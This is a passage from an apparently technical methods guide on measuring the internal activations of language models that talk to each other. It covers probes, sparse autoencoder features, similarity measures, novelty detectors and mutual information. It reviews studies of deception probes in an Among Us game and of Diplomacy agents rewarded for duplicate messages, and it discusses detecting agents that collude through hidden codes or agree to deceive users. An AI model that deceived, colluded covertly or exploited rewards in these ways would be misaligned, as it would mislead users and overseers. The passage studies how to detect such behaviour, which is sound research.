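A drawback of the middle layers is that, in most current models, a few dimensions reach enormous values there on a few tokens. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces these values to one or two early steps in the network, which add them to the residual stream. They stay there through the middle layers until a few late steps cancel them. In Qwen3-8B, they appear in the seventh of 36 layers and disappear in the last two.

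*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports activations from 24 open models run on the same 5,000 texts. In 20 of the models, some activations were above 100 and more than 1,000 times the median for the same token. The largest value listed for Qwen3-8B is 17,664, against a median of 3.14. For the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B it is 696,320, against 31.2. Peaks differ greatly between models of similar size from different families, so researchers need to check the particular model they use.

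These values can make cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors, almost useless. A cosine similarity of 1 means the directions are the same. For example, two vectors of 4,096 numbers might both have 17,664 in the same position and unrelated numbers of about 3 everywhere else. Their cosine similarity would be about 0.9999, although they are unrelated in the other 4,095 positions. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) raises the same problem and credits Timkey and van Schijndel, who described it in 2021.

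Averaging activations over a message can also be misleading, because one extreme value raises the average more in a short message than in a long one. If one token in a 50-token message has the value 17,664 in some dimension and the others have values near zero, the average is about 353. In a 200-token message it is about 88. If live messages are longer than solo ones, this dimension alone can produce a large difference between the conditions.

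*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that earlier work found these values mostly at the first token of a text or at delimiters such as punctuation and line breaks. This is a problem for anyone who records activations at the last token of a message, which is often a delimiter. Sun and colleagues also found that the normalisation step before each block turns such tokens into nearly constant vectors. A recording at one of these tokens could therefore look much the same in every condition and hide a real effect.

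Before choosing a position, the researcher should compare its largest value with its median. It also helps to leave the first token and delimiters out of averages, and to repeat the analysis without the few largest dimensions. Standardising each dimension prevents large values from dominating, but it can magnify rounding errors. Near 17,664, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 128 apart, about 40 times the median activation in that Qwen3-8B vector. It is better to drop any dimension whose solo standard deviation is close to its noise floor.

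Large values can also ruin a recording. Float16 can't represent numbers above 65,504, and Chen and colleagues measured a value of 245,760 in Gemma 3 4B. When Khatri ran that model in float16, 80% of the vectors and outputs he stored contained no usable numbers.

### Drift over an ordinary conversation

Even with clean recordings, activations late in a conversation differ from those at the start. Some of this difference has little to do with what is being discussed. Khatri trained separate probes for different positions, and where both runs had generated the same tokens, accuracy fell from 94.6% at the end of the prompt to 87.7% at the twentieth generated token. But content can also change a representation dramatically, which is the main rival explanation for any supposed interaction effect that builds up over many turns.

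Lampinen and colleagues provide the clearest evidence. They wrote sets of yes/no questions and trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate factual from non-factual answers. The training questions were generic, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. At different points in a conversation, they then added up, over a set of questions, the difference

probe score of the factual answer − probe score of the non-factual answer

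A positive total means that the probe still separates the answers correctly. A negative total means that the two have swapped sides.

The first experiment used a short exchange in which a user declares "opposite day" and asks for false answers. After a few turns, the probe classified factual answers as non-factual and vice versa. The probe might have been detecting whichever answer the model was supposed to give, so the later experiments included opposite-day examples in its training data.

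The swap happened anyway. They replayed two conversations that Gemma had not produced, one about whether the model was conscious and one in which it came to describe itself as a god while discussing chakras. The representation of generic facts stayed roughly the same in both. On questions about the topic of the conversation, the factual answers moved to the non-factual side. Gemma's answers changed as well:

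| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the consciousness conversation | Correct after the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | |
| Chakras | 77.8% | | 0% |

Lampinen and colleagues got similar probe results whether Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation or read it from a script.

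One of their tests produced a pattern that looks almost exactly like an interaction effect. A large model wrote an argument between two copies of a language model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. As Gemma processed this script, its representation of the answers swung back and forth with the speaker. A researcher who saw that pattern in a live debate might conclude that the two models were influencing each other, but here one model was reading a finished text. The researcher should also always compare B in the same role, because recordings taken while B presents its own view and while it reads A's may differ simply because the speaker has changed.

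Stories had a much weaker effect. After the model had apparently written a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, the representation barely changed, and a story about a conscious language model shifted it only somewhat. Lampinen and colleagues think the model's apparent role in the conversation matters more than the content. That seems plausible, but they tested only a few conversations and did not establish the mechanism. The change was weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4B version, so finding no drift in a small model is weak evidence that a large one has none.

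*The Assistant Axis* measured drift on a larger scale. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The conversations covered four topics, with 100 conversations on each. Gemma, Qwen and Llama stayed close to their usual assistant persona during coding and writing tasks. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, whichever model played the user.

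These were live conversations between two models, although the target model had no system prompt and the other model presented itself as a person. The same partners caused little drift when the subject was code, so the presence of a partner was not enough to cause much drift. A numerical summary of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous response. This would be expected if the latest message largely determines the position, since the size of the move also depends on where the model was before.

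Lampinen and colleagues found something similar when they added one exchange to the chakra conversation. In it, the user asked for a review and the model criticised its earlier answers. The exchange moved the representation much, but not all, of the way back. A good control therefore has to match the most recent messages as well as the length of the conversation.

The control follows from this. The researcher compares live runs with conversations in which B writes both sides or reads a script, matched for topic, number of turns and approximate number of tokens. The estimate at turn t is

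[live(t) − live(0)] − [one-model(t) − one-model(0)]

where turn 0 is the point before anyone has written a message. Suppose the live score rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over 15 turns, while the score in one-model conversations rises from 0.0 to 0.7. The live rise of 0.8 looks substantial, but ordinary drift accounts for 0.7 of it. Only 0.1 is left for the partner. The uncertainty should come from the number of separate conversations, since turns within one conversation are not independent.

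Matching the topic can remove some of A's influence on B from the comparison. If A is the reason B starts talking about consciousness, comparing their conversation with one-model conversations about consciousness leaves out that influence, so it makes sense to report results with and without matched topics. The researcher should also test the probe on a few generic questions at each measured turn, using a copy of the transcript so that the questions don't enter the conversation. If the probe fails on those too, its scores no longer mean what they meant in the solo runs.

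### How recording faults appear in the data

Most of these faults leave recognisable traces, which the researcher can look for before interpreting a difference.

| Fault | What the researcher sees |
|---|---|
| Different chat template | Live and solo scores already differ at turn 0, and a replay stops matching at the first changed marker |
| Text split into tokens again | A replay matches up to one word, and then the token counts and all later vectors differ |
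| Different batch size or number format | Small differences at every layer, with no common direction |
| Different quantisation of the weights | A difference from the first token onwards, often in a consistent direction, even on solo text |
| Numbers too large for the format | Infinite or missing values, often only in some layers |
| New text generated for the second recording | Two clusters in the early layers, with some pairs almost identical and others far apart |
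| Different punctuation at the chosen token | A large effect in early layers that shrinks when every run ends in the same token |
| Very large dimensions | Cosine similarity near 1 for unrelated texts, or an effect that disappears without a few dimensions |
| Averages over messages of unequal length | A few dimensions shrink roughly in proportion to message length |
| Each condition standardised separately | Every condition averages zero, although the raw scores differ |
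| Ordinary drift | One-model conversations show the same rise, and the gap closes at equal turns on the same topic |

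## Measuring a difference inside one model

Suppose a researcher has recorded B's activation vector at the end of "The venue I recommend is" in a few hundred solo and live runs, and standardised the vectors using statistics from the solo runs. B's activations could differ between the two conditions in several ways. The live vectors may have a different average, have the same average but more spread, or lie in a region that contains no solo vectors.

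### Whether the activations differ

The simplest measure is the difference of means:

d = (mean of the live vectors) − (mean of the solo vectors)

The difference of means subtracts the average activation vector of the solo runs from that of the live runs. The direction of the resulting vector shows which way the live runs moved on average, and its length shows how far. The method misses changes that cancel out. If every solo run scores 0 along some direction, while half of the live runs score +2 and half score −2, the difference of means along that direction is 0 even though every live run differs from every solo run.

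The length of d can also be misleading. With 4,096 standardised dimensions and 100 runs in each condition, chance gives d a length of about 9, because every dimension contributes a small random error. A real shift of 5 standard deviations along one dimension raises this to only about 10.3. It therefore helps to also compute d between two random groups of solo runs, of the same sizes as in the real comparison.

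A linear probe can find a smaller but consistent shift because it accounts for how much activations normally vary in each direction. The researcher trains it to distinguish live runs from solo ones, which gives a direction and a success rate on new runs. Researchers often report this rate as an AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random live run above a random solo one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

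A probe can also separate almost any 200 vectors in 4,096 dimensions perfectly, even if their labels are random, so only its performance on conversations outside the training data counts. It will use any cue that distinguishes the groups, including transcript length. It fails in the example with +2 and −2, where half of the live runs lie above the solo runs and half below, giving an AUROC of 0.5. A probe trained to detect something else, such as dishonesty, shows only whether the score for that property changed.

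Sparse autoencoder features produce a more readable result. For each feature j, the researcher computes

change in j = (share of live tokens on which j is active) − (share of solo tokens on which j is active)

The output is a list of features, most with plain-English labels. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) give a fuller procedure for comparing groups of prompts. They test each feature separately, correct for the large number of tests, and then drop features whose difference is statistically significant but too small to matter.

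Counting the tokens on which a feature is active is safer than counting the messages in which it appears. A feature that is active at random on 1% of tokens will appear at least once in 63% of 100-token messages and 98% of 400-token messages, so longer live messages alone would make it look more common. Frequencies also don't show how strongly features activate or which ones activate together. For example, two features might each be active in half of the runs in both conditions but occur together only in live runs.

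To catch differences of any kind, the researcher can compare the whole distributions. One such measure is the energy distance:

E = 2 × (average distance between a live and a solo vector) − (average distance between two live vectors) − (average distance between two solo vectors)

In the example with +2 and −2, this gives 2 × 2 − 2 − 0 = 2, so the measure detects the change that the mean and the probe missed. With unlimited data, E is zero only if the distributions are identical. But E is a single number and doesn't show what changed. With thousands of dimensions and only a few hundred runs, noise can also hide a change confined to one dimension.

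### When similar inputs make representations look alike

Similarity measures start from the other end and ask how much stayed the same. The most familiar is cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = a · b / (|a| |b|)

where a and b could be B's vectors for the same list of venues, once alone and once in conversation. It ignores the lengths of the vectors, and a few very large dimensions can dominate it.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares relations between items instead. Suppose B works through 100 venue lists, each once alone and once with a partner. In each condition, the researcher subtracts the average vector and then computes a 100 × 100 table of inner products, which records how similar every list is to every other. With K for the solo table and L for the live one,

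CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √( Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ² )

CKA is 1 if the lists have the same relations to each other in both conditions. Row i has to be the same venue list in both tables, or the comparison is meaningless. CKA misses any change that all the lists share, because subtracting the average removes it. If having a partner moved every vector by the same amount in the same direction, CKA would be 1, however large the move. A high CKA is therefore not evidence that interaction had no effect.

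CKA can also be high simply because some inputs are more alike than others. If 50 of the lists are about Lisbon and 50 about Oslo, almost any processing will keep the two groups apart, and both tables will show the same two blocks. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with image networks in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*. They made two "random" networks by adding heavy noise to every weight of a trained one, and the first layers of the two had a CKA of 0.99 on a sample of 20 images. A trained network and a version of it fine-tuned on similar images scored only 0.95, even though they are related.

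Their correction starts from a third table, K⁰, which records how similar the inputs are before any network processes them. For each network, they find the multiple of K⁰ that best fits its table and subtract it:

dK = K − αK⁰

They then convert the remainders back into valid similarity tables and compute CKA on them. The random pair's score fell to 0.43 and the related pair's to 0.72, so the related pair correctly scores higher.

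The effect can be strong. Suppose each of B's tables is three parts input similarity and one part something else, where the parts are uncorrelated and equally scaled, and the "something else" is entirely different in the two conditions. CKA is then 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9 before the correction and 0 after it.

Cui and colleagues also fine-tuned a multilingual text model on four languages and checked whether it stayed closer to its original state when the new language was more like English. The rank correlation was −0.36 with ordinary CKA and 0.92 with the corrected version. However, the method works best in early layers. In the last two of eight blocks of the image networks, neither version distinguished related networks from random ones. The correction also assumes that input similarity simply adds to the table, which becomes less plausible in later layers.

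For B, the researcher also has to choose K⁰, since text has no obvious equivalent of comparing pixels. One option is a separate text encoder, but a good encoder captures some of the same meaning that B does, so subtracting its table may remove what B represents in both conditions. It makes sense to report CKA with and without the correction.

Later work found that CKA is also inflated when there are too few items for the number of dimensions. For random noise, ordinary CKA is about D/(D + n), where D is the number of dimensions and n is the number of items. With 4,096 dimensions and 100 venue lists, two unrelated sets of vectors would score about 0.98. Real activations have correlated dimensions, so the effect is usually smaller, but it doesn't disappear. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) concludes that CKA is unreliable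 without a correction when there are more dimensions than items. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that in language-model activations, adding noise or shuffling the items even raised ordinary CKA, while a "debiased" version did not have this problem.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, offer a correction that works for any similarity measure. They shuffle the rows of one set many times, recompute the score each time, and count only similarity above what shuffling produces. If a study reports the best match over many pairs of layers, they also take the best match in each shuffle, because searching more layers produces higher scores by chance. After this correction, the reported tendency of larger networks to become more alike largely disappeared for global measures such as CKA, but agreement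 about which items are nearest neighbours remained.

Shuffling does not solve the problem that Cui and colleagues describe. It breaks the link between each venue list and its counterpart, but it also destroys the Lisbon and Oslo blocks that the two tables share, so similarity that comes only from the inputs will easily pass the test. Claiming that B represents the venues the same way with and without a partner requires both corrections.

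Alignment estimates can also be too low. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) found that a popular estimator can give very low values for perfectly aligned representations when a study samples both the inputs and the neurons sparsely. This problem mostly affects brain recordings, since a researcher can record all of B's dimensions, but it is a reason not to keep only a random few hundred of them to save disk space.

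### A large familiar shift and a small new one

All the measures so far test whether live and solo runs differ. They don't test whether a pattern is new, though studies often treat the two as the same question. A live run can differ from the average solo run and still have activations that are common in other solo runs.

In a simplified example, B has only three activation axes, which are measured in raw units and vary independently. Their standard deviations across solo runs are 3, 1 and 0.1. The live runs shift by 3 on the first axis in one experiment and by 0.5 on the third axis in another.

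| | Shift of 3 on the first axis | Shift of 0.5 on the third axis |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the difference of means | 3 | 0.5 |
| Shift in solo standard deviations | 1 | 5 |
| Solo runs at least this far from the mean on that axis, if normally distributed | 32% | fewer than 1 in a million |
| Part of the shift outside the first two axes | 0 | 0.5 |

The first shift is large, but about a third of B's solo runs are at least as far from the mean. The second is one-sixth the size, yet it lies far outside the variation in those runs.

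The standard way to express this in many dimensions is the Mahalanobis distance,

M = √( (x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m) )

where x is a new vector, m the mean of the solo vectors, and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. If the solo vectors follow a normal distribution, a large M means that x is improbable. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) uses this link to look for odd sentences in the layers of a language model.

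Standardising each dimension would reveal the shift on the third axis, but M also accounts for correlations. For example, two dimensions might each have a standard deviation of 1 and almost always rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.99. A run that is one standard deviation up on the first and one down on the second looks unremarkable on each dimension, but its Mahalanobis distance is about 14.

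Σ can't be inverted when there are fewer solo runs than dimensions, so researchers often compute M only along the main directions of variation. In the three-axis example, keeping only the two axes with the most variation would discard the one with the new pattern.

The other weakness is that ordinary variation across many dimensions can hide a large shift in one. An ordinary solo vector with 4,096 independent dimensions has a distance of about 64, because every dimension varies a little. A shift of 5 standard deviations on one dimension raises that to 64.2, which is well within normal variation. Averaging over many live runs, or looking at groups of dimensions separately, makes such a shift easier to find.

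A second novelty score looks only at what the main directions leave out:

r = | (x − m) − P(x − m) |

Here P keeps the part of a vector that lies in the main solo subspace, the few directions along which solo runs vary most. With the first two axes as the main subspace, r is 0 for the first shift and 0.5 for the second, compared with about 0.1 for a typical solo run. But r does not detect new behaviour inside the subspace. A run at 30 on the first axis would be ten standard deviations out and still have r = 0, so both M within the subspace and r outside it are worth reporting.

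The third score uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress solo activations and rebuild them. If x̂ is the rebuilt version of x, the score is the reconstruction error |x − x̂|. An autoencoder can capture curved patterns that a flat subspace can't. But some autoencoders rebuild unfamiliar vectors well, and some familiar text is hard to rebuild, so the researcher can interpret the error only by comparing it with the error on solo runs kept out of training.

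Novelty can also occur with little change in the average. If one live run in a hundred shifts by 5 standard deviations and the rest don't change, the mean shifts by only 0.05 standard deviations. Researchers studying rare events, such as two agents agreeing to deceive a user, should therefore look at the most extreme runs as well as the averages.

### New compared with what

Every novelty score depends on the reference set, which is the set of runs used to compute m, Σ or the main subspace, or to train the autoencoder. If this set contains only single-turn prompts, any dialogue looks new, including one that B writes by itself. The score is then correct, but it can't be used to tell whether interaction caused the novelty.

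In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it mentioned Bob. They then trained novelty detectors on only easy Alice questions and tested whether the detectors could flag the Bob cases among harder questions.

With just two names, a detector could succeed by noticing that "Alice" was missing. So Johnston and colleagues introduced 16 names of each kind and tested the detectors on names the detectors had not seen. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance got worse, often by a lot, or failed to improve on every task except modular addition. Even detectors that could also learn from unlabelled test questions had average AUROCs of at most 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, and no detector worked across all models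 and tasks. The detectors had been partly picking up unusual names rather than unusual reasoning. In B's case, a detector could similarly pick up the line "your partner is another AI agent" rather than unusual reasoning.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) also used a reference set of only easy Alice questions, but its test compared Bob's hard questions with Alice's hard questions. Both groups were unfamiliar to the detector, so difficulty alone couldn't separate them. The equivalent safeguard for B is to compare live runs with one-model dialogues that are also missing from the reference set. If both look equally new, the novelty comes from dialogue in general.

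The researcher can also widen the reference set step by step until the novelty of the live runs stops falling. At each step, the researcher resets the threshold so that 1% of the solo vectors left out of the reference set exceed it. The percentages below are invented.

| Reference set | Live vectors above the threshold |
|---|---|
| Single-turn prompts | 94% |
| + long documents | 80% |
| + chats with human users | 22% |
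| + dialogues in which B writes both sides | 6% |
| + scripted dialogues on the same topics | 3% |
| Twice as many examples of every kind | 3% |

In the last row, 3% of live vectors are above a threshold that 1% would exceed anyway. Only this small excess is a candidate for something B doesn't do alone, and another kind of solo text might still account for it. A researcher who stopped after the first row would report that almost everything in the live runs is new.

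The last row matters because rare events can look new in a small sample. One score that Johnston and colleagues tried counts the sparse autoencoder features active in a test case but never in the reference set. A feature that is active in one in a thousand solo runs has a 61% chance of being absent from 500 solo runs, so many of the features this score counts will just be rare.

Replays of the live runs themselves don't belong in the reference set, because novelty would then vanish whatever had happened.

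Novelty can also fall because the detector has become less sensitive. Suppose the solo runs form two tight clusters, at −5 and +5 on some axis. Their mean is 0, so a live run at 0 gets the lowest possible Mahalanobis distance even though no solo run is near it. A score based on each vector's nearest neighbours, such as the local outlier factor that Johnston and colleagues also tested, handles this case better. To check the detector's sensitivity, one can add a shift of known size to some held-out solo vectors after every widening. If the detector no longer finds the shift, low novelty is weak evidence that the live runs resemble the solo runs.

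### What a fixed dictionary can't show

Sparse autoencoder features also have a reference set, which is the text used to train the autoencoder. The features form a fixed dictionary that may have no entry for an unfamiliar pattern.

If the dictionary has features only for the first two axes, no feature responds to the earlier shift of 0.5 on the third. The entire shift ends up in the reconstruction error, which studies of feature frequencies usually leave out.

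Suppose we add a feature with the direction (0, 0.8, 0.6), which people have labelled "politeness" because it is active on polite text. If features respond in proportion to their overlap with the vector, the shift activates this one at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The researcher sees more "politeness" in live runs, although nothing about politeness has changed. The reconstruction error falls only from 0.5 to 0.4, so most of the pattern is still missing from the description. The researcher could get some warning of this by checking whether the error is higher in live runs than in one-model dialogues of the same length.

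Labels can be wrong on familiar text as well. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando describe a feature in a Gemma 2 model that was automatically labeled as being about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting, but that actually responded to informal French. For another feature, explanations as different as computer code and medical research remained about equally good. They had a language model test each label on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar texts that shouldn't, and then revise the label. The revised label scored better than the original for 64 to 83% of features, depending on which model did the revising, but the scores came from the same measures that guided the revisions.

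The meaning of a feature may also shift during a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders rely on meanings staying constant across a context, and their results on factuality call that assumption into question. They also found that pushing activations along one direction could have very different effects at different points in a conversation. A label based on short web texts is therefore weak evidence of what a feature does at turn 20 of an exchange between two models. The researcher would need to test the label on texts from that stage, including some that one model wrote alone.

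### Three studies of models playing games

Researchers often use games to study the internals of interacting models, because the rules create reasons to cooperate or deceive. None of the three studies here included a solo baseline.

The smallest was a hackathon project on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do badly if both betray. Two agents based on Llama 3.3 70B played up to 50 rounds, with prompts that assigned strategies such as "always cooperate" or "always defect". After a game, the developers ran the full history through the model and averaged the activations of sparse autoencoder features at layer 50. They examined the 20 most active features and a set they had chosen in advance for themes such as deception and power-seeking. Features related to deception were active under almost every strategy, and the developers concluded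 that the agents systematically develop such representations.

The prompt could be a simpler explanation. It cast each agent as a person under arrest for a serious crime who had to choose whether to confess or stay silent. A prisoner who confessed while the other stayed silent would go free. A model that reads such a story will probably activate features about trust and trickery whether or not it is playing against anyone. The project compared strategies with one another, so it can't rule this out. The developers could easily have added a solo baseline that used the same story with a made-up list of moves and no opponent. They first scored features by counting active tokens, which made scores rise with the length of the game, but later fixed this by switching to averages.

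Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) worked on a much larger scale in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-235B to play Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of negotiation, and collected 6,400 game records from two training runs. They then ran 900 records from the more successful run through a different model, Gemma 3 27B, and looked for features in Gemma whose activity on Qwen's own text rose or fell over Qwen's training.

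The features thus tag text and do not measure the players' activations, as Yan and colleagues state. The features picked up some odd habits in the player, which increasingly posed as Napoleon, with royal titles, as training went on. It also sent duplicate messages, which earned it a small reward, and began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned it nothing.

Yan and colleagues tested their findings more thoroughly than most. They showed language-model judges two short excerpts and asked which came from later in training, with and without a proposed description of what had changed. The description significantly improved the judges' accuracy for 90% of grouped features, 45% of single features and 21% of hypotheses a language model had written from summaries of the games. Hints helped people less reliably in a study with 32 volunteers. One about dividing the map into spheres of influence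 raised accuracy by 52 percentage points, but one about switching languages lowered it by 28 points, partly because some excerpts contained no language switching.

They also put ten of the behaviours into the prompt of an untrained player, whose average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. The evidence for this gain may be weaker than reported. The reported test statistic of 2.91 fits 20 games per condition, but the description gives ten. With ten games, the statistic would be about 2.1 if the reported spreads are standard deviations.

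Yan and colleagues compare early with late training, and a successful run with an unsuccessful one. The main limitation is that every game in these comparisons includes other players, so the comparisons can't isolate the effect of interaction. The player may have learned its Napoleon act from negotiating, or simply because training rewarded a certain style of message.

The study that examines the models' internals most directly is by Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025). In *Among Us*, named after the video game, five crewmates try to finish tasks and identify two impostors, who try to eliminate them without being caught. Each player is a language model that receives the rules and its role, but no suggestions about how to deceive. Probes read the residual stream of Phi-4 at layer 20 of 40. Their training data came from outside the game and included questions paired with an instruction to pretend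 to be honest or dishonest. One probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception in the game.

These figures are impressive for probes trained without data from the game, but the deception label in this study correlates very strongly with being an impostor, because crewmates almost never lie. The prompt also gives each player its role, so a probe could do well by detecting the word "impostor" and its associations. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge both the correlation and this possibility, and they kept the prompts simple and published scores for individual tokens to help readers judge it.

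The study's results for sparse autoencoder features in Llama 3.3 70B show that a feature's label is an unreliable guide to how well it separates impostors from crewmates. A feature about promoting honesty had an AUROC of 0.967, and one about deceptive actions had 0.851. Several other honesty features scored 0.5, which is chance level, but a feature that was never active would also score 0.5. A feature labelled "contexts involving deception" scored 0.182, meaning that it was usually more active in crewmates, so anyone who chose it by its label to detect impostors would have tended to suspect the wrong players. The study suggests that this feature may respond to players analysing deception rather than practising it.

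As in the other two studies, every player played with others, so the results concern roles within an interaction. A solo baseline would again be feasible, because the game software gives each player a written account of what has happened so far, and a researcher could make one up without running any other players.

The later paper *Telling FIBS* (2026) starts to separate role from lying by sorting statements from the same game environment by whether the speaker is an impostor and whether the statement is false. Crewmates rarely lie, so all 1,616 examples of crewmate lies came from instructing a model to assert a particular falsehood. A probe that flags these crewmates can't be relying on the impostor role, but it could be detecting traces of the instruction in how they phrase the lie.

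## Measuring patterns shared between models

Some patterns involve two models. For example, when agents A and B each hold one share of a secret bit, comparing A's live and solo runs can't reveal the bit. Researchers have to measure how the two agents' activations vary together across runs, usually with tools from information theory.

### Shared information and synergy

The entropy of a variable X, written H(X), measures uncertainty about it in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between two variables is

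I(X; Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X, Y)

where H(X, Y) is the entropy of the pair. It is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y, and it is zero when the two are independent. For a pair of agents, X and Y could be their scores on a probe or their whole activation vectors, with one value of each per run.

Suppose agents A and B both read the same random bit and store it. Each agent's state has an entropy of 1 bit, and the pair also has an entropy of 1 bit, because the second state adds no information to the first. The mutual information is therefore 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit, although neither agent has affected the other.

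Conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), measures how much information X and Y share, on average, once a third variable Z is known. If Z is the bit that both agents read, it determines both of their states, so I(X; Y | Z) = 0.

Exclusive-or behaves differently. Its output Y is 1 if two inputs differ and 0 if they match:

| X₁ | X₂ | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

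If the inputs are independent coin flips, learning X₁ leaves Y equally likely to be 0 or 1. So I(X₁; Y) = 0, and likewise I(X₂; Y) = 0. But the two inputs together determine the output, so I(X₁, X₂; Y) = 1 bit. Information that several variables carry jointly and none carries alone is called synergy, and here all the information is synergistic. The secret bit works the same way, with X₁ and X₂ as the agents' shares and Y as the secret.

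Exclusive-or also shows that conditioning can create dependence. X₁ and X₂ are independent, but once Y is known, either one determines the other, so I(X₁; X₂ | Y) = 1 bit. A study of conversations can create such dependence by accident. Suppose agents A and B each choose Lisbon or Oslo by an independent coin flip, and the researcher analyses only the runs that ended in agreement. In those runs, the agents' choices always match, although neither agent influenced the other.

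### What to hold fixed

The activations of agents that work on the same task or read the same transcript will share information even if the agents don't influence each other. Conditioning on whatever the agents have in common can correct for this, but with frozen models it can easily remove the effects of real influence too.

In the conference venue example, suppose that the list covers either Lisbon or Oslo, at random, and that A also has a private budget, either high or low. In the live condition, A tells B the budget. In the other condition, B has a substitute partner discussing the same list. If both agents' activations record everything they have read, the mutual information between them is:

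| | Nothing held fixed | List held fixed | List and messages held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| B reads A's own message | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 |
| B reads a message from another conversation | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |

If nothing is held fixed, the agents share information even when B never hears from this A, because both have read the list. Holding the list fixed removes the information they share from reading it and leaves the 1 bit that A's message carried to B. Holding the message fixed as well removes A's influence from the measurement, because the message was the only way A could affect B.

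The zeros in the last column don't depend on the details of the example. Since h = f(W, context) for a frozen model, A's activations are a constant once A's full context is known, and a constant shares no information with anything:

I(h of A; h of B | context of A) = 0

A researcher who conditions on everything will never find shared patterns, apart from numerical noise, whether the agents collude openly, collude in code or have nothing to do with each other. Without any conditioning, the researcher will almost always find some.

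What to hold fixed depends on the claim. To show that A's messages carried information to B, a researcher should hold fixed what the experiment gave both agents, such as the task and any common instructions, but not the messages. To show that the agents coordinated through a hidden code, it would make sense to hold fixed the apparent meaning of the messages, for instance with a summary of each one, and let the exact wording vary. Any remaining dependence could come from a code, but also from ordinary details that the summary left out. Holding both full contexts fixed is useful only for showing that something other than text connects the models. The expected dependence is then zero, and a clear departure from zero would suggest a channel like the inserted vectors in Ramesh and Li's system, or a fault in the logs.

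Mutual information measures how two agents' activations vary together across runs, so shared weights, which are the same in every run, can't produce it alone. Two copies of a model that read unrelated texts share no information, but their activations may still have high cosine similarity because the copies have the same weights. Mutual information does depend heavily on shared text, which grows with every turn.

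### Agents that never spoke

Two agents can also end up knowing much the same things without exchanging a word. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, had language models control a robot and a humanoid in a simulated house. The two started in different rooms, could see only part of the house, and had to complete household tasks together. At the end of each episode, the researchers computed

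overlap = (things both agents had seen) / (things at least one had seen)

where the things were rooms, furniture and objects. They also computed the overlap in what each agent had either seen or heard about from its partner. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were:

| Condition | Overlap in things seen | Overlap in things seen or heard about | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 0.92 | 0.92 | 71% |
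| Each message uses up a step | 0.67 | 0.51 | 53% |
| Messages are free | 0.65 | 0.61 | 41% |

The overlap in things seen was two-thirds for pairs that talked and higher for silent pairs exploring the same house. One plausible reason is that an agent that hears what is in a room doesn't need to go and look. Prompts that encouraged more messages raised the talking pairs' overlap to at most 0.75. Without the silent pairs for comparison, the two-thirds overlap could easily be mistaken for a sign that conversation had given the agents a common picture of the house.

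The messages also contained many errors. Between 60 and 69% of the things the agents mentioned had been seen by neither of them. Such a mention adds an item to the listener's picture but not to the speaker's, which lowers the overlap. When Dongre and Hakkani-Tür excluded these mentions, counting messages raised the overlap by 0.06 to 0.19. So the accurate mentions did bring the agents closer together, though not enough to match the silent pairs.

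These figures compare lists of things, not activations, but the same baseline would be easy to run for activations by giving two agents the same task with the message channel switched off.

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they record two people's brains at once, a method called hyperscanning. *Social Neuro AI* (Bolotta and Dumas, 2022) describes an experiment in which brain activity synchronised between people who were spontaneously imitating each other's hand movements. In another, the coupling between two people's brain signals increased while they took turns speaking, even though they couldn't see each other.

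Common input, rather than interaction, could plausibly explain why activity in the two brains rises and falls together. Two strangers who listen to the same recording in separate rooms may well show the same pattern, and in a conversation both people, including the speaker, hear every word. Similar brains may also respond to the same input in similar ways. Bolotta and Dumas mention a simulation in which similar anatomy and internal dynamics made it easier for two brains to synchronise. This similarity is roughly the biological counterpart of shared weights.

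The effect of a partner's message on the listener is much easier to study in language models than in brains. With models, a researcher can replay a conversation with one word changed and measure the effect directly, which nobody can do with a brain.

### Finding groups of agents

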